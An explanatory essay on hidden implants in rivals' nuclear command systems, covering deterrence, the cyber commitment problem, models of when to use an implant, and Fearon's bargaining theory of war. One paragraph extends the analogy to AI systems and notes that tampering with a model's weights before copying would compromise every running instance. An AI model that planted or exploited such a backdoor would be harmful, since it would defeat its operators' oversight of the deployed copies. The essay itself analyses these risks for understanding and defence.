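# Secret implants in a rival's forces and how they make conflict more likely

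## Retaliation, command systems and implants

An implant is a hidden change that one party, the attacker, makes to the software, hardware, data or AI model of a rival, the target, so that it can use the change later. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016), the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argued that implants in the systems that control nuclear weapons make a crisis between nuclear powers more likely to end in war. They reasoned that such an implant works only while it stays secret, and that the secrecy leaves the target trusting a deterrent it no longer has. Their argument draws on a few ideas from nuclear strategy, some of which date back to the 1950s.

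### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence by retaliation means preventing an attack by threatening to hit back. The threat has to hold even if the enemy strikes first at the weapons needed to carry it out. In 1958, Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that people confused deterrence with matching the enemy's bombers and rockets. One old atomic bomb from an obsolete bomber might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles, so a country with a large force could still be left with almost nothing to retaliate with. An Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial on his argument, also titled *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, described the test as what a country would have left after the first strike.

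The weapons a party would use to hit back are its retaliatory force. The force is secure if a first strike cannot disable it, and strategists call the ability to answer such a strike a "second strike". A rough way to write down what deters is

$$R = N \times s \times c$$

where $N$ is the number of weapons the target owns, $s$ is the share that survives a first strike, and $c$ is the share of the survivors that receive a valid order and then work. With 200 missiles, of which a quarter survive and nine in ten of those work, $R$ is 45. The figures are only illustrative, but they show that a large $N$ is worth nothing if either of the other two terms falls to zero. Nuclear states protect $s$ by spreading their weapons over land, air and sea. They don't need $R$ to be large. Since one missile can kill millions of people, Gartzke and Lindsay reckon that even a small chance of a few launches gives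 an enemy little to gain from war.

The enemy also has to know about $R$ to be deterred by it. During the Cold War the Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign attachés and let satellites photograph its bases. It could do this safely because, unlike most military secrets, the existence of a missile is of very little use to someone trying to stop it.

Counterforce is an attack on the opponent's weapons and command system, meant to prevent or limit retaliation. Long (2017) contrasts it with countervalue attack, which targets things the other state values but that have little military use, such as general industry or its financial system. In the terms above, counterforce is meant to reduce $s$ or $c$. It has obvious appeal to a state that thinks war may come anyway. It also worries many theorists, because a side that could disarm its rival by moving first has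 a reason to do so, and the rival knows it.

Attacks on command systems predate modern hacking. Gartzke and Lindsay describe Canopy Wing, a secret American programme known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. Its reported measures included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines. The details are sketchy, but they fit what historians know of other American counterforce efforts.

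### Brinkmanship

Rivals with secure forces still had disputes they wanted to win, such as those over Berlin and Cuba. Neither side could credibly threaten to deliberately start a war that would destroy them both. They could instead practice brinkmanship, in which each side takes steps that make such a war somewhat more likely to make the other back down.

The usual model is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. With made-up payoffs (side A's first in each cell):

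| | B backs down | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A backs down | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| A stands firm | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

Suppose A thinks B will stand firm with probability $q$. Standing firm is then worth $(1-q) - 100q$ to A, and backing down is worth $-q$, so A does better by standing firm only if $q$ is below 1 in 100. Each side therefore tries to convince the other that it will not back down. How far it dares to go depends on how bad it thinks the outcome would be for itself if neither side backed down, which depends on its estimate of the other side's $R$.

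The Chicken model has a well-known problem. If both sides are terrified of the crash, it is hard to see how either can threaten it. The economist Thomas Schelling answered with the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which nobody decides on war but events may get out of control. Gartzke and Lindsay find this strained because it requires leaders to act irrationally or at random. They still use Chicken because nuclear crises have looked like tests of nerve.

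### The command system and its four parts

Weapons that survive an attack are useless if nobody can order their use. The RAND memorandum *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* therefore concluded that the control system must itself survive the attack it is meant to deter. That system is now called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. It has to meet what Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, calls the "always-never" criteria: the weapons must always be ready when legitimate leaders give the order, and nobody must ever be able to fire them by accident or without authority. Safeguards against an unauthorised launch can also obstruct an authorised one. An implant that disables a retaliatory force undermines the "always" criterion.

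NC3 has four parts, and an intruder could do something different to each.

- Warning sensors are the infrared satellites and ground radars that detect missile launches. An intruder could blind them, or make them report an attack that is not happening. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) has had false launch indications from faulty computer components and loose circuits, and once from a training tape that someone had loaded into the live system.
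- Command centres are where leaders judge the situation and issue orders. An intruder could listen in on their deliberations or corrupt the databases behind their war plans. It might also suppress a real order or insert a false one.
- The forces are the missiles, bombers and submarines, all of which run on embedded computers. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) gives the examples of a bomber that cannot take off because its computers keep rebooting, and a submarine that a small change of program makes noisier and so easier to find.
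- Communications tie the other three together. An intruder could read the messages that pass over them or corrupt them on the way.

Many senior American officers rate the cyber threat to the present US nuclear command system as "fairly minimal", according to *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, because it uses hard-wired, point-to-point links and has few connections to the outside world. The planned replacement runs on internet-style networks, which removes much of that protection. Government testers using fairly simple tools also took control of new weapons systems under development and went largely unnoticed. Smaller nuclear powers such as North Korea may be easier to penetrate than the United States.

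Lindsay, however, thinks it is extremely difficult to get covert control of a nuclear command system from a distance. NORAD, after all, caught its false alarms. The public evidence shows that vulnerabilities exist, but not that anyone has used one to disable a nuclear force. Because states classify both their command systems and their hacking, outsiders are poorly placed to settle the question.

### What an implant consists of

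It helps to take an implant apart into access, effect and trigger.

An attacker can gain the access needed to change a target's system through a network connection, an insider, brief physical contact or a supplier. Cutting the system off from the internet closes only the first of these routes, and people carelessly carry data across the gap anyway. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that a command network's centralisation and complexity help to explain both an attacker's chance of getting in and how far the damage could spread.

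An implant's effect is what it does once it is active. It might stop a message, alter a reading or keep a missile from launching. A tool that only copies information has access but disables nothing, though it can look much like a disabling tool to whoever finds it.

The trigger is the event that switches the effect on. It could be a signal from the attacker, a date, or something in the target's own operations, such as a launch order. Gartzke and Lindsay mention that an attacker could use radio to activate implants in hard-to-reach hardware components. A signal lets the attacker control when the implant takes effect, but requires a path into the target's systems that still works in the middle of a crisis. A trigger inside the target's own procedures needs no such path, but the attacker has to rely on a guess, perhaps years old, about what those procedures will be.

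Preparing such an attack takes time, so the attacker has to place the implant long before the crisis. Lindsay lists the preparations as long reconnaissance, expertise in the particular weapons, rehearsal, and some study of how the people on the other side will behave when their equipment fails. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* likewise says that the attacker would "almost certainly" penetrate a rival's missile systems in advance.

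### Disabling without destroying

In 2010, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear-armed missiles for an hour. An improperly installed circuit card caused the failure, and no attacker was involved. The missiles were undamaged, so anyone counting them by satellite would have seen no change.

An implant can do the same on purpose, but it gives the target no warning before it is triggered. The crews in Wyoming knew at once that something was wrong, but a target with an untriggered implant goes on counting the same number of weapons, and so does every outside observer. In the formula, $N$ and $s$ are unchanged, while $c$ has dropped to near zero in the one situation where it matters. Both sides know what the target has lost when a missile field is bombed, whereas only the attacker knows what it has lost to an implant.

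Disabling a rival's command system is also less final than destroying it. The implant prevents retaliation only for a time, and once the target recovers, it will expect the worst and rush to get its weapons working. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore doubt that any state would plan to disable a rival's command system without also planning to strike the weapons themselves.

The same distinctions apply to an AI system, if one imagines it as a party that could retaliate. Its forces would be its running copies, the separate instances of the model. Every copy has the same weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so an attacker who altered the weights before anyone made the copies would affect all of them. Nuclear arsenals are usually more varied, and Gartzke and Lindsay recommend variety among components as a defence. The copies run on hardware, which an attacker could stop without touching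 the model. Both the copies and the hardware depend on suppliers of software and data. This closely parallels the nuclear case, where Lindsay includes the research, testing and procurement behind each sensor and link among the things a state must watch, and *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* treats any supplier of a part as a possible way in.

### Where the thesis came from

The 1983 film *WarGames* is about a teenager who hacks into NORAD and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan saw it and asked a room of officials and members of Congress whether such a thing could really happen. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* dates his question to 8 June 1983. A week later, General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered that "the problem is much worse than you think," according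 to a New York Times account quoted in *WarGames and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016).

On 17 September 1984, fifteen months after the question, Reagan issued a White House directive titled *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It set up a steering group of cabinet members and made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for examining how vulnerable government systems were. The directive does not mention the film, and the link between them is based on later accounts. It dealt mainly with the risk of foreign powers obtaining American secrets, and the declassified text does not address the possibility that a rival could secretly disable weapons while leaving them in place.

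By the 2010s scholars were arguing over how much hacking mattered in war. Some thought it gave weak states and terrorists a new means of mass destruction, while others thought it mostly made strong governments a little stronger. Gartzke and Lindsay held the second view but treated nuclear command as the big exception. Others had already worried about the hacking of nuclear command systems. Stephen Cimbala, for one, feared that leaders who saw gaps suddenly open in their warning system might launch rather than wait. Gartzke and Lindsay thought attacks that the target does not notice were even more dangerous than the noticeable kind Cimbala described.

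They wrote the paper for a workshop that the Stanford Cyber Policy Program held in March 2016, and the *Journal of Cybersecurity* published it in 2017. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, has since turned the idea into a formal game based on Chicken. The two original authors returned to the idea in *The Cyber Commitment Problem and the Destabilization of Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of the book *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies*. The commitment problem, which is central to their argument, is that an attacker cannot prove it has an implant without giving the target the information needed to remove it. In 2019, Lindsay listed twenty-one ways in which cyber operations might lead to nuclear escalation. He called this one the most dangerous, but described all of them as very unlikely.

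## Why the attacker hides the implant and when it uses it

Gartzke and Lindsay argue that an attacker with an implant in a rival's missiles will usually keep it secret for later use, rather than tell the rival before any war that its missiles no longer work and demand a concession. The attacker then has to choose when to use the implant, and one saved for a bigger occasion may be gone before that occasion comes.

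### The cyber commitment problem

Suppose the attacker tells the target, "We can stop your missiles from launching." A rival with an implant might say this, but so might a rival without one, since the sentence costs nothing to say. Let $h$ be the chance, in the target's eyes, that its rival has an implant. Let $b$ be the chance that a rival without one would bluff, and assume that a rival with one always makes the threat. After hearing it, the target should put the chance of an implant at

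$$\frac{h}{h + (1-h)\,b}$$

If $h$ is 0.1 and every rival without an implant would bluff, the answer is still 0.1, so the target has learned nothing.

To make its threat believable, the attacker has to give details or a demonstration that a bluffer could not. It might name the component it has altered, or disable a particular missile at an hour it has announced. Either would show the target where to look. As Gartzke and Lindsay describe the dilemma, a threat detailed enough to convince the target also gives it enough information to patch or reconfigure its systems, while a vaguer threat looks like casual bluffing.

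The attacker hides the implant because the target cannot credibly promise not to look for it, which is known as a commitment problem. If the target could make that promise, the attacker could safely prove that it had an implant. Both sides would then know what the missiles were worth and could bargain on that basis. Pearl Harbor is an older example. Japan could not use its planned attack as a threat, because the United States could not credibly promise to leave its fleet where it was after hearing the details.

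Most military plans become less useful when the enemy learns of them, but a hacking tool can become nearly useless. Stuxnet, the worm that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, yet defenders had patched against it within weeks of its discovery. A zero-day, a way to exploit a software flaw that the defenders don't yet know about, can sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars but is worth almost nothing once it is public. Gartzke and Lindsay contrast this with secretly arming rebels, who still have their weapons after the operation is exposed.

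Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme, which is why the Soviet Union could parade its missiles. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* is the usual illustration of what goes wrong when a state hides them instead. In the film, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but fails to tell anyone, so the machine deters nobody. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) points out that the machine did not need secrecy to work, so the Soviets could have announced it and lost nothing. Announcing an implant, however, may break it. The paper's real-world example is the alleged American effort to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If North Korea understood which flaws these methods exploit, it could fix them.

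### When an attacker can afford to reveal it

The commitment problem has exceptions, and Gartzke and Lindsay give three.

Some implants may be too hard to remove in the time available. If the target needs three weeks to replace a part in every missile, and the crisis will be over in one, the attacker can prove that the implant exists and still be able to use it during the crisis. This is the exception that matters most for nuclear forces. But the attacker must judge the repair time correctly and be sure that the target cannot work around the fault with other weapons. Gartzke and Lindsay offer this only as a possibility, with implants buried in hardware as their example.

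A general reputation for skill may also deter. Iran's discovery of what had happened to its centrifuges, and Edward Snowden's leaks about American electronic spying, probably made other states warier of the United States. In the formula above, a reputation raises $h$, which makes every American threat somewhat more believable, including the empty ones. But the target still cannot tell which of its systems are affected, or whether any are. American officials did not want either disclosure, which suggests that they valued the lost secrets more than the reputation.

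The remaining exception is ransomware, in which a criminal locks a victim's files and sells the key. The locked screen is all the proof the victim needs. Ransomware works when the ransom is lower than the cost of investigating or reinstalling the system. That condition is unlikely to hold between nuclear powers, because the attacker would want a major political concession and the target would spend almost anything to regain control of its missiles.

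Green and Long explain more generally when states reveal secret capabilities, based on how hard the capability would be to replace and how easily the adversary could counter it. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted radio traffic of the Soviet air defence forces to show that Moscow was lying. The Soviets learned from this that Americans were listening, but the United States had other ways to listen, and the air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. By contrast, the United States kept its methods of tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s secret for fear that the Soviets would build quieter submarines. When a spy ring gave the secret away, the United States needed years to recover even part of its ability to track them.

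In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) apply the same reasoning to long peacetime competitions. They find that states are more likely to signal a capability if they could duplicate it and if they doubt that the adversary can respond. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, explains that earlier scholars had concentrated on crises and wars, when losing a secret can mean losing a battle. In a long peacetime rivalry, a state also wants to impress allies and discourage opponents, and may accept some military loss to do so. An implant in a command system fits neither of Green and Long's conditions well, since it is hard to replace and the target can often fix the flaw with little effort. Green and Long think this made concealing Canopy Wing an easy choice for the United States. Lindsay (2020), in *Digital Strangelove*, reports that the Soviets changed their communications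 protocols after a spy told them about Canopy Wing.

### Showing the effect and hiding the mechanism

Green and Long suggest that a state can sometimes avoid this dilemma by showing what a weapon does while misleading the enemy about how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. After learning from a French source what Soviet spies were looking for, it fed them false technical information. The Soviets came to believe that stealth was real, but in 1988 the CIA had no evidence that they had built a system to counter it. Holmes similarly suggests that the owner of an anti-ship missile could prove its range and accuracy without releasing the engineering data.

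The benefits of revealing a weapon probably do not extend to implants, because an implant sits in the target's own equipment. Once the target believes that some of its missiles will not fire, it can take them apart, swap the components or change the procedures, and it may fix the fault without ever learning how the attacker got in. With a stealth bomber, which stays in its owner's hangar, the enemy has to work out the secrets from outside. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* uses three bombers or strike aircraft and a series of missile-defence experiments to show the benefits of revealing weapons, and all of these stayed in American hands.

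Another exception requires no threat. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) presents a formal model of sabotage that makes a target doubt its own competence. At Iran's Natanz plant, perhaps more than 20% of the centrifuges were failing, compared with up to 10% in normal operation, while the instruments showed nothing wrong. Iranian officials fired scientists and shut down large blocks of machines. If a state is already under sanctions over a project, such doubts can lead it to give the project up without ever learning that it was attacked.

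The effect weakens once the target expects sabotage. In a made-up example, a government thinks there is an 80% chance that its engineers are competent, and a test fails 20% of the time if they are and 80% of the time if they are not. After one failed test, its confidence in them should drop to 50%. If it also thinks there is an even chance that a foreign power has rigged the test to fail, the same failure lowers its confidence only to about 73%, because the failure has another possible explanation. In the limit, Vićić and colleagues find, the attacker gains nothing from the sabotage but has to keep spending resources on it. If it stopped, the target would see more successes while still discounting its failures, and would pursue the project with more confidence than before.

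Their mechanism therefore gives the attacker another reason to keep its abilities secret, but it doesn't make an unused implant useful for coercion. The target has to see its equipment failing, and a dormant implant in a missile force causes no failures.

### What secrecy costs the attacker

Secrecy also causes problems for the attacker. The United States restricts its most sensitive weapons to special access programmes, each with its own short list of people who may know about it. Green and Long report that even in classified wargames, many players are not on these lists. A designer of such games called the hidden weapons "magic pixie dust", because the players have to trust that they exist and will work. The few officials who can see everything are senior and very busy. Most of a government's crisis planners might therefore not know what it has planted in its rival's systems, or what would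 happen to those implants if a crisis went on for months.

Holmes adds that a weapon nobody practises with tends to underperform and may not work at all. This risk is especially high for implants, because the attacker can rehearse on a copy of the target's system but cannot fully test the implant on the real one without risking discovery. Lindsay also notes that almost every cyber operation needs custom engineering for its target, whereas a state can test a standard nuclear weapon design on a range or in a simulation.

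### A model of when to use it

The attacker now has an implant that it cannot easily threaten with, and has to decide when to use it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, treat this as a trade-off between the stakes today and the chance of higher stakes later. Their model applies to any means of exploiting a weakness in a target's computers. It has four ingredients:

- The stakes $s$ are what the attacker would gain by using the implant now. It knows today's stakes, and it knows how likely various stakes are in future, but not when they will come.
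- Persistence $P$ is the chance that an implant the attacker leaves unused will still work next period.
- Stealth $S$ is the chance that an implant the attacker does use will still work next period.
- The discount factor $w$ is how much a gain next period is worth today. At 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now.

The attacker picks a threshold $T$ and uses the implant whenever the stakes reach it. Write $p$ for the chance that they do in any one period, and $G$ for the average stakes when they do. The value $V$ of owning the implant is then

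$$V = p\,(G + wSV) + (1-p)\,wPV$$

The first term covers the periods in which the attacker uses the implant. It gets $G$, plus the discounted value of an implant that has survived being used. The second covers the periods in which it waits and gets only the discounted value of an implant that has survived being left alone. Solving for $V$ gives

$$V = \frac{pG}{(1 - wP) + p\,w(P - S)}$$

Now let the stakes each period be the roll of a die, from 1 to 6, and suppose that using the implant always destroys it, so $S$ is 0. That seems about right for an implant that stops missiles from launching, since the target can hardly fail to notice. With $w$ at 0.9, the formula gives these values:

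| Use the implant on a roll of | Chance of use each period | Average stakes when used | Value if persistence is 0.9 | Value if persistence is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 6/6 | 3.5 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 2 or more | 5/6 | 4.0 | 3.85 | **3.60** |
| 3 or more | 4/6 | 4.5 | 4.11 | 3.53 |
| 4 or more | 3/6 | 5.0 | **4.20** | 3.23 |
| 5 or more | 2/6 | 5.5 | 3.99 | 2.62 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6.0 | 3.08 | 1.60 |

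An attacker whose implant has a 90% chance of lasting another period should wait for a roll of 4 or higher. If the chance is only 50%, it should use the implant on any roll except a 1. Using the implant now yields $s$, while waiting yields $wPV$. When persistence is 0.9, waiting is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 4.20$, or about 3.4, which is more than the attacker would get by using the implant on a roll of 3. When persistence is 0.5, waiting is worth only about 1.6, so the attacker does better to use the implant even on a roll of 2.

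### Why faster patching can mean earlier attacks

A target can lower the implant's persistence by updating its software often and checking its equipment carefully. One benefit for the target is that the implant becomes less valuable, with its best value falling from 4.20 to 3.60 in the example. An attacker might then decide not to build it at all.

Faster patching does not necessarily reduce the chance that an attacker uses an implant it already has. At a persistence of 0.9 and a threshold of 4, the chance that the attacker eventually uses the implant before losing it is about 91%. If persistence falls to 0.5 and the threshold stays at 4, the chance drops to 67%. But the attacker's best reply is to lower its threshold to 2, which brings the chance back up to 91%. The occasions on which it uses the implant then change. The chance that it does so on a 6 falls from about 30% to 18%, while the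 chance that it does so on a 2 or a 3 rises from zero to 36%.

Whether that tradeoff is good depends on what the numbers stand for. If a 6 is a nuclear crisis and a 2 is a trade dispute, a target might accept more frequent trouble to make the worst case rarer. The tradeoff would be bad if an attack on a command system during a minor dispute could itself start a war.

Unlike persistence, stealth lowers the threshold for using a tool. In Axelrod and Iliev's table for a persistence of 0.8, the best threshold falls from 3 to 1 as stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.8, because an attacker that can use a tool repeatedly has little reason to save it. So one would expect spies to use their copying tools all the time, while sabotage tools go unused. Lindsay describes the wish to keep access to a rival's systems as a source of restraint separate from any fear of retaliation.

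The best threshold also depends on how the stakes are distributed. Axelrod and Iliev observe that the biggest events in international affairs are far bigger than typical ones, and they suggest a die whose faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With that die, the best threshold in the example rises from the fourth face to the fifth when persistence is 0.9, and from the second to the fourth when it is 0.5. An implant in a nuclear command system is an extreme case because it is worth little in an ordinary year and might be worth a great deal on the eve of a nuclear war. The model therefore suggests that its owner would usually hold it back for a grave crisis, so the target can infer very little from a quiet decade about whether its systems are clean.

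### How well the model fits

Axelrod and Iliev tried their model on several cases, and Stuxnet fits it reasonably well. Stuxnet relied on four zero-day exploits, any of which someone else might have found, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers hid it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months. The stakes were high, since delaying Iran would be worth much less once it could build a bomb. Low persistence, good stealth and high stakes all favour early use, and the attackers seem to have used Stuxnet as soon as they could.

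Their clearest example of bad timing comes from trade. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler after a collision near disputed islands. China, which controlled 97% of world exports of rare-earth metals, abruptly stopped shipping them. Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in mines and processing elsewhere so that nobody could cut off their supply again. If China had not used its hold on the market then, it might have kept it for years, and it could probably have used it to gain something more valuable than the release of one fishing captain.

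These are explanations after the fact, and almost any date of attack would fit some choice of $P$, $S$ and stakes. According to a University of Kent blog post published soon after the paper, using the model means guessing some probabilities and then measuring things nobody can measure. That objection is fair if one wants to calculate a date of attack. It matters less for the direction of the effects, such as lower persistence leading to a lower threshold, which one can work out without the exact numbers.

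A bigger difficulty for nuclear crises is the assumption that each period's stakes are independent of the last. Axelrod and Iliev accept that this is a poor assumption over very short intervals, and a crisis that builds over a week is exactly that. Persistence is also unlikely to stay constant. A frightened government checks its equipment, changes its codes and moves to backup systems, so the implant may be most likely to disappear just when the stakes are rising. The attacker would then feel a strong use-or-lose pressure, meaning an incentive to act now because the capability may soon be gone. (The target can come under the same pressure over its missiles if it learns of the implant.)

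Doubt about whether the implant will work makes the attacker more patient only if an attempt has harmful consequences beyond the loss of the implant, such as retaliation. If the implant has a 60% chance of working and the attacker loses nothing else when it fails, every value in the table shrinks by the same proportion and the best thresholds don't change. Subtracting a fixed 2 from the value of every use to account for further harm raises the thresholds from 4 to 5 and from 2 to 3.

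### How long implants last

Evidence on software flaws gives a rough figure for persistence in the model. Axelrod and Iliev cite research on the Chrome and Firefox browsers, in which others independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5% of the known flaws over three years. They conclude that a tool built on one of those flaws would have had a persistence close to 1. For stealth, they cite an average duration of 312 days for attacks that used zero-days. A flaw can remain usable even after it is published, since about 30% of published flaws in one study still had no patch after a month.

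RAND's 2017 study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that they last an average of 6.9 years after discovery. About a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The average corresponds to a yearly persistence of roughly 0.86. A tool that needs four such exploits at once, as Stuxnet did, would have a persistence of about 0.55 if the exploits fail independently. These values are close to the two cases in the table, so the persistence of real attackers' tools might vary enough that some attackers would wait for a 4 and others would settle for a 2.

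An exploit may only let the attacker in, and an implant already in place can keep working after the target fixes the vulnerability. The implant can also stop working before then if the target replaces the machine it is on. Nobody outside the governments concerned has comparable figures for implants in military systems.

The browser and RAND figures also come from a period when people did most of the searching for flaws. Axelrod and Iliev argue that more effort spent searching lowers the persistence of each existing tool, because somebody else is more likely to find the same flaw and report or sell it. The attacker should then use its tools sooner and when less is at stake. They were writing about the growing market for zero-days, but AI systems that search code for flaws also increase that effort.

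AI could also help the attacker find a new way in quickly, so losing an implant would matter less. In the die example, with persistence at 0.9, the attacker's best threshold drops from 4 to 3 if it has an even chance each period of replacing a lost implant. Better flaw-finding therefore pushes towards earlier use whether it helps the defender remove implants or the attacker replace them. The effect would be much weaker for an implant in a physical component that nobody can find by reading code.

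### The pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers carried by members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded at about the same time. Hand-held radios exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people and wounded thousands, including civilians. Israel had hidden explosives in the devices before Hezbollah received them. In November, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged approving the pager operation.

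Under the model, Israel had reason to wait before using the pagers. They had almost no stealth, because nobody would carry one after the first explosions, and they were worth most at the start of a full-scale war, when they could confuse Hezbollah's fighters and disrupt its communications. American officials told the news site Axios anonymously that Israel had planned to use them then, but brought the attack forward because it feared that Hezbollah was about to discover the explosives. If so, Israel had suddenly and sharply lowered its estimate of the pagers' persistence, and it used them when less was at stake than in the war it had been saving them for.

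The officials worked for a different government from the one that made the decision, and Israel may have been about to escalate anyway. If so, fear of discovery brought the attack forward by days rather than months. Israel's cabinet had just made the return of residents to the north of the country a formal aim of the war. Within two weeks Israel had killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and sent troops into southern Lebanon.

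## How a hidden advantage turns a crisis into a war

While an implant stays hidden, the attacker and the target enter every dispute with different ideas of what would happen if they fought. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that this makes war more likely, relying on a theory that treats war as a failure of bargaining. The political scientist James Fearon gave the theory its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

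### A split that both sides prefer to war

War is costly, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the fighting produces. Fearon concludes that an explanation of a war has to show why the two governments failed to find a deal that would have spared them the costs, not just that each side had something to gain.

He gives the example of two people dividing $100. If they can't agree, they can fight for the whole sum at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20, or $30, to each. Both are better off with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

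In general, let the stake be worth 1 and let the two sides bargain over the attacker's share. Write $p_A$ for the attacker's estimate of its own chance of winning a war, and $p_T$ for the target's estimate of that same chance. Their costs of fighting, as fractions of the stake, are $c_A$ and $c_T$. The attacker will accept no less than $p_A - c_A$, and the target will give up no more than $p_T + c_T$. A peaceful split therefore exists only if

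$$p_A - p_T \le c_A + c_T$$

If both sides put the attacker's chance of winning at 0.5, and war would do each of them damage worth 0.2 of the stake, both would accept any split that gives the attacker between 0.3 and 0.7. This assumes that they can divide the stake and that neither likes to gamble. Fearon thinks both assumptions are usually reasonable, since governments can pay each other or trade one issue against another.

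Now suppose the attacker has an implant that would cripple the target's forces at the start of a war, and that this raises the attacker's estimate of its chance of winning to 0.95. The target doesn't know about the implant, so its estimate of the attacker's chance stays at 0.5. The attacker now wants at least 0.75 and the target still offers at most 0.7, so no deal is possible. If they fight, the target's true expected value is 1 − 0.95 − 0.2 = −0.15. It would have been much better off with a quarter of the stake, and would have accepted that if it had known about the implant.

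A smaller advantage would still leave room for a deal. If the implant raised the attacker's estimate only to 0.85, the attacker would want 0.65, and the two sides could settle anywhere between 0.65 and 0.7. Their estimates have to differ by more than their combined costs of fighting to rule out a deal, so a hidden advantage is most likely to cause a war when both sides expect those costs to be low. An advantage that only narrows the range of possible deals may still be dangerous. Fearon suspects that governments have more trouble finding a deal when few are available and each government is also unsure how much the other minds fighting.

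### Why the attacker stays silent

The same arithmetic shows what the attacker would get by disclosing the implant.

| | Attacker's estimate | Target's estimate | Attacker wants at least | Target offers at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No implant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hidden implant | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| Disclosed, and the target can't remove it | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 | everything |
| Disclosed, and the target patches it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

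If the target could not remove the implant, disclosing it would bring peace on the attacker's terms. But if the target patches it, the old bargaining range returns, and the attacker can get at most 0.7 from a settlement. The attacker expects 0.75 from fighting, so it does not disclose the implant.

Fearon finds two main ways rational governments can end up at war. A government may have private information that it has reason to conceal or misstate, or two governments may both want a deal but be unable to trust each other to keep it. An implant involves both problems, since the cyber commitment problem keeps the attacker's knowledge of the balance of power private.

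The war between Japan and Russia in 1904 is an example of a hidden military advantage leading to war. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform had improved their own army. Japan repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but the Russians made no real concessions because they did not believe it would dare to attack. Japan could not easily correct them, because they had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its army, and explaining how it planned to win might have helped Russia prevent that.

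Russia had a better chance of learning the truth than the target of a well-hidden implant would. Britain, Japan's new ally, already knew more about the Japanese army than other European powers did.

An attacker might try to convey its confidence without giving the details, for instance by mobilising troops. Fearon explains that such a signal is informative only if a weaker or less determined state would hesitate to send it, which usually means that sending it must raise the risk of war. Verbal warnings are easy to dismiss. In July 1914, Russian diplomats warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg." Mobilisation is harder to dismiss, but it shows only that the attacker is willing to fight. The target can attribute this willingness to bravado or strong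 feelings about the dispute, and keep trusting its missiles.

### Why nuclear war needs a different model

Since $p_A$ and $p_T$ are probabilities, they can't differ by more than 1. If the two sides' combined losses from a war would exceed the value of the whole stake, no disagreement about who would win can rule out a deal. The losses from a nuclear war would far exceed the value of almost anything the two sides could be arguing about.

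Even a small chance of nuclear war makes a deal possible again in the example. Suppose each side would lose 20 times the value of the stake in a nuclear war. If both sides think a conventional war has a 1 in 800 chance of becoming nuclear, each side's expected loss from war rises by 0.025 of the stake, which is barely enough for them to agree on a share of 0.725. If only the target worries about escalation, because the attacker trusts its implant to protect it from nuclear retaliation, the chance must be at least 1 in 400.

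For nuclear rivals, then, there is always a way to split what they are disputing that both prefer to a nuclear war. Brinkmanship can still lead them into a nuclear war unintentionally. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* presents a formal model that combines brinkmanship with conventional war. In the model, states may be willing to fight a conventional war even though it could accidentally escalate to a nuclear exchange.

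The political scientist Robert Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike it would run in order to prevail. Let $w$ be the value of winning, $s$ the cost of giving in and $d$ the cost of disaster. Running a risk $r$ is worth $w(1-r) - dr$, while giving in is worth $-s$. The two are equal when

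$$r = \frac{w+s}{w+d}$$

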